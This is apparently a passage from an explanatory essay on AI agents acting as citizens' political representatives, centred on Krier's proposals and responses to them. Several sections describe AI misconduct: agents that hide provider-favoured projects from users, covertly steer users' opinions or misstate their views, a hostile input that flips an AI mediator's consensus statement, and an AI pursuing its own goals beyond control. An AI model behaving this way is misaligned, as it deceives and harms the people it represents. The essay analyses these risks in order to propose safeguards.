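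Researchers also disagree about what an agent should aim for. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an agent by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would with the person it represents present. They show that fine-tuning models for this role is feasible in a consensus-finding exercise. But an agent could pass this test while misstating the views of someone in a small minority, whose contribution rarely changes the outcome.

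*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that most studies treat the agent as a delegate, which should do what the person it represents would do. A trustee would act in that person's best interests, even against their stated wishes. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct biases such as the endowment effect or reproduce them. A trustee might vote more wisely than the citizen, but it would be hard to consider those votes the citizen's own.

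### Law, provider and user

Krier compares an agent's loyalties to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, so an agent can't help its user commit fraud or obtain materials for a bioweapon. Next come the terms set by the agent's provider, which may rule out topics the company considers harmful to its brand. Within those limits, the agent works for its user, who should be able to adjust it freely and keep their profile private.

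This order makes sense for an agent that books travel, but is riskier for one that takes part in politics. If a company finds a subject embarrassing, its customers' agents might stay silent about it in a public debate. Krier relies on users to switch to a competitor in that case. The outer layer has a similar weakness, because governments write the law. Where a government bans protests, a law-abiding agent couldn't help citizens organise one.

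In Krier's scheme, the state also defines property and constitutional rights, runs the criminal justice system and enforces contracts, for example when a delivery company refuses to pay the fee agreed for its truck. It must also forbid acts that nobody can price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Someone who wants to do that isn't looking for a deal, and Krier concedes that bargaining agents can do little to stop them.

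Krier's examples of harm that can't be priced are clear. A laboratory that wants to study dangerous viruses is harder to classify. Its work may save lives, but there is a small risk of an accident that the laboratory could never pay for. Agents could estimate the risk, but a public authority would still have to decide whether to allow the work. The leaner state that Krier wants would therefore need considerable scientific expertise.

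### Rulers who can't bind themselves

Private bargains work because courts can enforce them, but nobody outside the state can enforce a bargain with it. Krier discusses this problem using the "political Coase theorem", the idea that citizens and rulers could bargain their way to efficient policies no matter who holds power. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the theorem fails because rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later.

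For example, a ruler might promise to take only $20 of every $100 that merchants earn from a port they build. Both sides would gain from the port, but once it exists the ruler can take $90, and merchants who expect this won't build it. Better negotiating agents don't help, because both sides already know which deal they want.

In response, Krier proposes making abuses more visible and strengthening the institutions that restrain rulers. Agents' deals would leave public records, which would make theft and bribery more politically damaging. Software would audit public spending, look for signs that an industry had captured its regulator, and help resolve disputes. In one of his examples, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party must make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. He could still bribe an official in secret, but automated audits would make that riskier.

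This is a good answer to hidden corruption, but it helps less with the port, where everyone can already see the ruler taking the money. Publicity restrains rulers only if voters, courts or protesters can punish them, so Krier's solution works best in countries that already have some of the restraints he wants to strengthen.

It also matters who controls the auditing software, since a government that runs it could switch it off or use it against citizens. The Dutch government monitored welfare benefits with automated systems and little human involvement. Sorota writes in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that this led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The software monitored claimants, and journalists and members of parliament had to expose what the officials had done.

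Krier also expects the state to become gradually more automated. In an earlier paper, he, Bullock and Hammond warned that this could remove officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Unless independent courts, opposition parties and citizens' own agents have access to the audit records, automation could weaken this restraint on rulers while strengthening another.

### Organised groups and the habit of deference

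The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think the wider debate about AI and democracy pays too much attention to polite deliberation and too little to power. Farrell explains their view in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. They mainly criticize randomly chosen panels of citizens, which can tell officials what the public thinks but have no authority to act for the public and aren't accountable to it afterwards. In real democracies, he writes, people struggle over power and resources, and the best hope is to moderate that struggle.

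Krier avoids part of this criticism because his agents bargain over conflicting interests and each one answers to a principal. But he writes as if citizens mostly already have preferences that agents can learn and combine. Farrell and Han argue that people form their political views in groups and learn to compromise there. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. Its members were deeply divided when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, but leaders who had met regularly for years kept it together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

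The coalitions that Krier expects agents to form in a nanosecond would have no such history. They could work well for a single dispute over a factory, but members would have little reason to stay when their interests diverged. Agents might be more useful to a group like ISAIAH, which could use them to find out what its members agree on.

Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, worries more about what happens to citizens. He argues that people already vote every few years and leave most decisions to officials and experts, and that AI will make it even easier to defer. People also want the government to recognise that their voice counts, and he doesn't think transparent algorithms can provide that recognition, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed".

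Sorota cites a Pew study which found that people open fewer links when Google shows them an AI summary, but this finding is not closely related to politics. The Habermolt trial, in which few users ever revised their agents' opinions, is more relevant. Sorota does support AI that helps people deliberate, such as Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, which sorts thousands of comments to show where the public agrees and disagrees. Low and colleagues call this kind of AI a mediator and distinguish it from a representative, which takes part on someone's behalf and is the kind Krier's proposal depends on.

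Krier acknowledges that his system could produce "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", with agents blocking new building near their users' homes far more effectively than residents do now. He also says minorities might be able to hold majorities hostage. He doesn't want everyone's agents managing nuclear safety or monetary policy. He regards these as problems of institutional design that economists and policymakers can work on, but offers no specific rule for which decisions to keep away from agents.

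In the podcast, Benzell compared the idea to the video game *Helldivers 2*, whose fascist state calls its system "Managed Democracy". In the game, citizens fill in a questionnaire about their preferences and an algorithm calculates the best policy for everyone. Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable. He said democracy would lose the participation it needs if agents inferred everything and people did nothing, and that people should choose where to exercise their own judgement.

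Krier preferred a much more modest example than the continuous liquid democracy in his essay. An agent might tell him that the council is planning a road he would often use and ask whether he wants to comment. He wouldn't have gone to the council meeting anyway, so he loses nothing by having the agent follow it. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who used to attend and now stays at home. Krier admitted to Benzell and Fradkin that he feels a similar temptation with reading, and sometimes asks AI to summarise papers he would otherwise have read in full.

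## Krier's 2026 writing on institutional reform, persuasion and shared knowledge

Krier's 2025 essay was mostly about what personal agents could do for people. In 2026 he wrote more about the institutions around them. In a January post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he said the most useful work of the coming years would be using AI to improve and reform liberal democracy, including the rule of law, the separation of powers and free speech.

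Krier argues that inefficiency, though frustrating, limits what people can do with power. For example, a mayor who wants to punish a critic needs staff to search years of planning records, and they may be slow, busy or unwilling. If AI agents do the work quickly and exactly as the mayor asks, that protection disappears. He concludes that once people can carry out their wishes this easily, "the 'rules of the game' matter more than ever".

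Ordinary public services rely on inefficiency too. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, appeals over British welfare benefits have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared in 2022. The timing doesn't prove that the tools caused the rise. But if tedious forms used to put off people with a good case, they held down spending in a way no legislature had voted for. The article predicts that agents will increase demand much further, and says governments will have to clarify their rules because adding more friction would start an arms race with their own citizens.

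### Vetoes and schemers

Krier has two worries about how people will respond. One is an anti-elite populism that wants "vetocracy everywhere", meaning a system in which so many groups can block a decision that little gets done. For example, if a new railway needs the consent of 20 bodies, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the railway has only a 36% chance of going ahead. With 40 bodies, the chance falls to 13%.

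This fits awkwardly with his own proposal from four months earlier, in which a developer needed every homeowner's consent. Krier had seen the problem, since he wanted to charge people who blocked worthwhile projects. But without those charges, his bargaining scheme would create many new vetoes.

He also worries about political operatives who think any means are acceptable if they help the cause. He calls this "instrumental convergence for political operators", borrowing a term from AI safety for the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as money and influence. He says this attitude leads to bad policy and unsavoury alliances. He doesn't say how AI would affect it, though an operative with capable agents would presumably need fewer people to help.

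Krier wants technologists to respond by working with constitutional scholars, game theorists and public choice economists (who study how self-interest shapes the behaviour of politicians and officials), rather than by reinventing politics from first principles. He also wants those experts to take AI seriously and stop writing "obsolete op-eds about how AI is fake".

The post's most concrete example is a local councillor who suddenly has 1,000 agents. Krier asks what the councillor could do that was unthinkable before, and points out that residents would have better tools for holding the councillor to account. Academics could look for bylaws and incentives that get in the way of progress. He wants this to produce "streamlined coordination rather than automated obstruction".

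The same agents could improve a public decision or obstruct it. Suppose a councillor proposes a bus lane. A resident's agent might read the whole plan overnight and find that the lane blocks the entrance to a clinic. It might also file 400 objections. If the law makes the council answer each one before work begins, they could stop the project regardless of their merit. A rule that groups identical objections and sets a deadline for answering them would make obstruction harder while still letting residents use agents to find real problems. So Krier is probably right that procedural rules deserve more attention, although he doesn't propose any in the post.

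### Who writes the rules for the companies

Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution, made a related argument the same month. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026) reprints part of his essay, which distinguishes three meanings of "AI dictatorship". A company could become too powerful to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could pursue its own goals and nobody could stop it. Hall thinks lumping these together makes it hard to work out which safeguards would help, but he regards all three as problems of unchecked power, which political thinkers have studied since antiquity.

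Krier's post is mainly about the rules that bind governments and citizens, while Hall also wants rules for AI companies. Anthropic had just published a revised "constitution" for its model Claude. Hall found it thoughtful but said it wasn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. This matters for Krier's councillor because one company could change the model behind both the councillor's and the residents' agents on the same day.

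Hall sets out a fuller programme in *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in his newsletter, Free Systems. He proposes that a company accept outside reviewers who can halt its work, on condition that its competitors do the same, much as countries do in arms control. He admits that companies have weak incentives to give up power. He thinks commercial advantage, public pressure and the threat of regulation are each too weak to make them do it, so reformers need to combine all three.

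Critics find this kind of writing too grand. *ai as social technology* cites Hall's work as an example of speculative writing in which AI removes the defects of human institutions, and argues that such writing is more likely to mislead smart people than to guide public action. That is a bit unfair to Hall, who says outright that intelligence can't resolve conflicts of values and who mostly recommends small experiments. But one of his own experiments supports the critics. He gave a set of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing else done. Agents left to design their own institutions may produce the obstruction that Krier fears.

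### Putting AI into government

In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, on his newsletter Technologik, Krier explains why he thinks governments should start soon. The essay is mainly about whether AI systems that improve AI could transform the economy almost overnight. He doubts it, because court cases, regulation, old computer systems and people's reluctance to change slow the adoption of new technology. When software automates 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can determine how long the whole process takes. If a planning application takes 100 days and five of those are spent on human judgement, it will still take five days when software does everything else instantly.

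He therefore thinks there is "a window of time to upgrade our institutions", and that using AI inside them is one of the best ways to do it. He compares this to the early internet, which courts, regulators and civil society had to adopt to do their jobs.

This essay and the January post are in some tension. In one, human friction slows everything down, and in the other, it no longer protects people from power. Both can be true if adoption is uneven. A claimant can start using an agent today, while the benefits office may need years to buy one, so friction disappears for claimants before it does for the office.

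Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, report that US federal agencies disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. They are troubled by plans to hand sensitive functions to AI and by how little the government explains about them. Krier's advice to deploy AI across government doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps a judge find precedents and one that helps an agency choose whom to investigate. His January post supplies the missing condition that the rules on the use of power have to improve along with the tools.

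Hall suggests some fairly modest jobs that agents could do for citizens, such as watching school board meetings and flagging decisions that affect their user, filing public comments, or claiming benefits the user never got around to requesting. He notes that Krier wrote that same week about automated delegates that serve people in politics. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a forum essay sceptical of the wider idea, grants that it is better for people to have AI representatives than for only companies and states to have them.

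### AI for epistemics

An agent that reports on the council also shapes what its user knows about it. "AI for epistemics" is the usual name for work on tools that help people judge information, for example by checking claims, tracing sources or making forecasts. Hall sees a precedent in newspapers. He cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American papers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder.

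AI could do the same on a larger scale, but that depends on which sources the models can access. Hall's group found that in Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. This can happen without anyone intending it. When a newspaper blocks AI companies from its archive for sound commercial reasons, the models rely more on sources that publish for free.

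Hall recommends better tests of how models handle political questions, and new ways to pay news organisations for access. He also suggests testing models on geopolitical forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events. That won't help with much of politics. A model can learn from its mistakes about whether a ceasefire will hold, but no later event will settle whether a town should value quiet streets over cheap housing.

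Personalised explanations could also reduce shared knowledge. If each person's agent explains the budget in terms suited to them, neighbours may discuss different facts even if every explanation is accurate. Newspapers had many faults, but all of a paper's readers saw the same front page.

"Cognitive security" is the defensive side of this work, protecting people's thinking from manipulation. Its scope is hard to define. A commenter on *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area*, a 2026 forum post, describes a man who used ChatGPT for four hours a day and stopped once his anxiety about a romance went away. Another comment compares the problem to computer security and suggests both testing models for weaknesses and strengthening people's own defences. Testing the model alone would have missed what was wrong in the man's case.

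### Would anyone notice a disloyal agent?

Krier relies mainly on the market to guard against manipulation. In his 2025 essay, he expects agents to compete for users, who can easily switch, so an agent that serves its maker at users' expense will lose customers. This should work well against crude disloyalty. If an agent keeps booking expensive hotels owned by its provider's partners, users can compare prices and leave.

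Political advice is harder to check. Suppose an agent tells its user about nine of the ten planning decisions that affect her this year, but leaves out a data centre that its provider wants to build. The nine alerts are useful, and she gets nothing like a bill that would reveal the omission. If she hears about the data centre later, she'll probably assume the agent made a mistake. Economists call something a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Legal advice is the standard example, and governments usually regulate lawyers as well as letting them compete.

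Switching may not be easy either. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that agents controlled by the dominant internet companies or their challengers will probably deepen surveillance and lock users in. An agent that has spent five years learning someone's preferences is hard to replace unless they can take the record with them. Kapoor and colleagues want users to control their own agents, which they say requires public access to computing power and capable models, open standards that let different systems work together, and market regulation. Those measures would make the competition Krier describes much more plausible, but several of them need the state to act first.

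Some faults would survive even perfect competition, because every provider has them. Hall found that AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording could easily flip the recommendations. He also found that agents given repetitive, grinding work took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists more often. He worries that an agent's stated values can drift while it works, so an agent that matched its user in January may not match her in June. He doesn't take the finding about personas as a sign that the agents were conscious or rebelling.

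An agent could also try to change its user's mind, for example by arguing against her view of an economic policy whenever the subject comes up, without telling her that this is deliberate. She may notice and switch to another provider if it pushes hard. But if it is patient and each argument is reasonable, she has little to complain about, since an honest agent would sometimes disagree with her too.

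Even small shifts in opinion can matter when one company serves a large part of the electorate. If one voter in 100 changed sides, the margin between two candidates would move by two points, enough to decide a close election. It is unclear whether a shift in opinion on an economic policy would change how people vote.

More importantly, an agent that acts for someone can misstate her views in a negotiation, or leave out the data centre, without persuading her of anything. Such an omission wouldn't change her beliefs about the policy, so a survey of users' opinions wouldn't reveal it.

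Krier's own examples also include steering that the user agrees to. In the 2025 essay, Krier imagines a health insurer offering someone a lower premium if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food. When she is about to buy a soft drink, the manufacturer's agent offers her a discount on a healthier one. She has consented to this and may well be glad of it, but after a few years it would be hard to tell which of her tastes the agent had learned and which it had produced. The forum essay on AI representatives calls this the weak point of nearly all purely economic approaches, because they ignore where people's preferences come from.

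Krier describes the personal agent as a "fiduciary extension" of its user. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first, and courts can enforce that duty even though clients often can't judge the work. Hall wants something similar for political agents, along with technical guarantees that would make violations detectable. Outside testers could also create 1,000 fictitious users, give their agents a year of planning decisions, and count how often the agents failed to mention the provider's own projects. A single customer couldn't find that pattern, even if switching providers were easy.

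### Helping groups to deliberate

The abilities that make AI persuasive can also help people understand each other. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, which Krier's employer, Google DeepMind, built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system gave the group the statement with the best combined ranking, the participants criticised it, and the system revised it.

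Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead. Their views also moved closer together after the process, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is better than a trained professional. The system's practical advantage is that it can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

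Agreement isn't always a sign of good deliberation, since a persuasive enough mediator could bring people together around its own view. The Habermas Machine partly guards against this, because participants criticise the draft before the system finishes it. But a corrupted mediator would affect every group it served, which is one form of the manipulation in the middle of the democratic process that Bullock and colleagues warned about. In Gudiño-Rosero's later attack, one hostile contribution often reversed a consensus statement, so an outsider might not need to control the system to manipulate the result.

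The 2026 Habermolt trial went further by letting agents deliberate in their users' place. Few users ever revised what their agents had written, so the trial lost much of the checking that made the earlier design reassuring. The evidence so far supports using AI to mediate between people more strongly than using it to replace them.

Governments have begun to use simpler tools that sort and summarise what the public tells them. Micah Weinberg describes several in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026). Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly contested land-use question. Weinberg says a municipal government couldn't have handled that many detailed comments before. California used similar tools to consult people about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

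Weinberg thinks the technology is ready, but that institutions aren't prepared to use it. Parliaments, councils and electoral commissions mostly lack staff who can evaluate these tools, so they depend on private vendors. These institutions write vague specifications, which the vendors interpret generously, and often waive their audit rights or use them poorly. Electoral technology has international monitoring norms, but AI for public deliberation has no established standard.

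The resulting errors can be very hard to see. In one of Weinberg's hypothetical cases, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold those 200 comments into a general category called "community impact" and still describe the other 98% well. The organisers won't notice because they used the software to avoid reading all the comments themselves.

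Weinberg would require independent tests showing that a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human readers do, and would bar any tool that fails. A city could run such a test fairly cheaply by having people read a sample of comments, although a sample of 500 would include only about ten from those 200 residents. Weinberg also wants participants to see how the software categorised their contribution and to be able to flag mistakes. Participants are the people most likely to spot an error, provided they check.

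Weinberg therefore puts hiring, standards and publicly owned software ahead of further work on AI capabilities. Krier also wants to reform institutions, but he expects AI to do much of the work. However, an agency needs some expertise before it can buy AI well, and the agencies that most need help have the least expertise. Public-sector pay makes it hard to recruit specialists. A councillor with 1,000 AI agents would still need at least one staff member who could tell when the agents were wrong.
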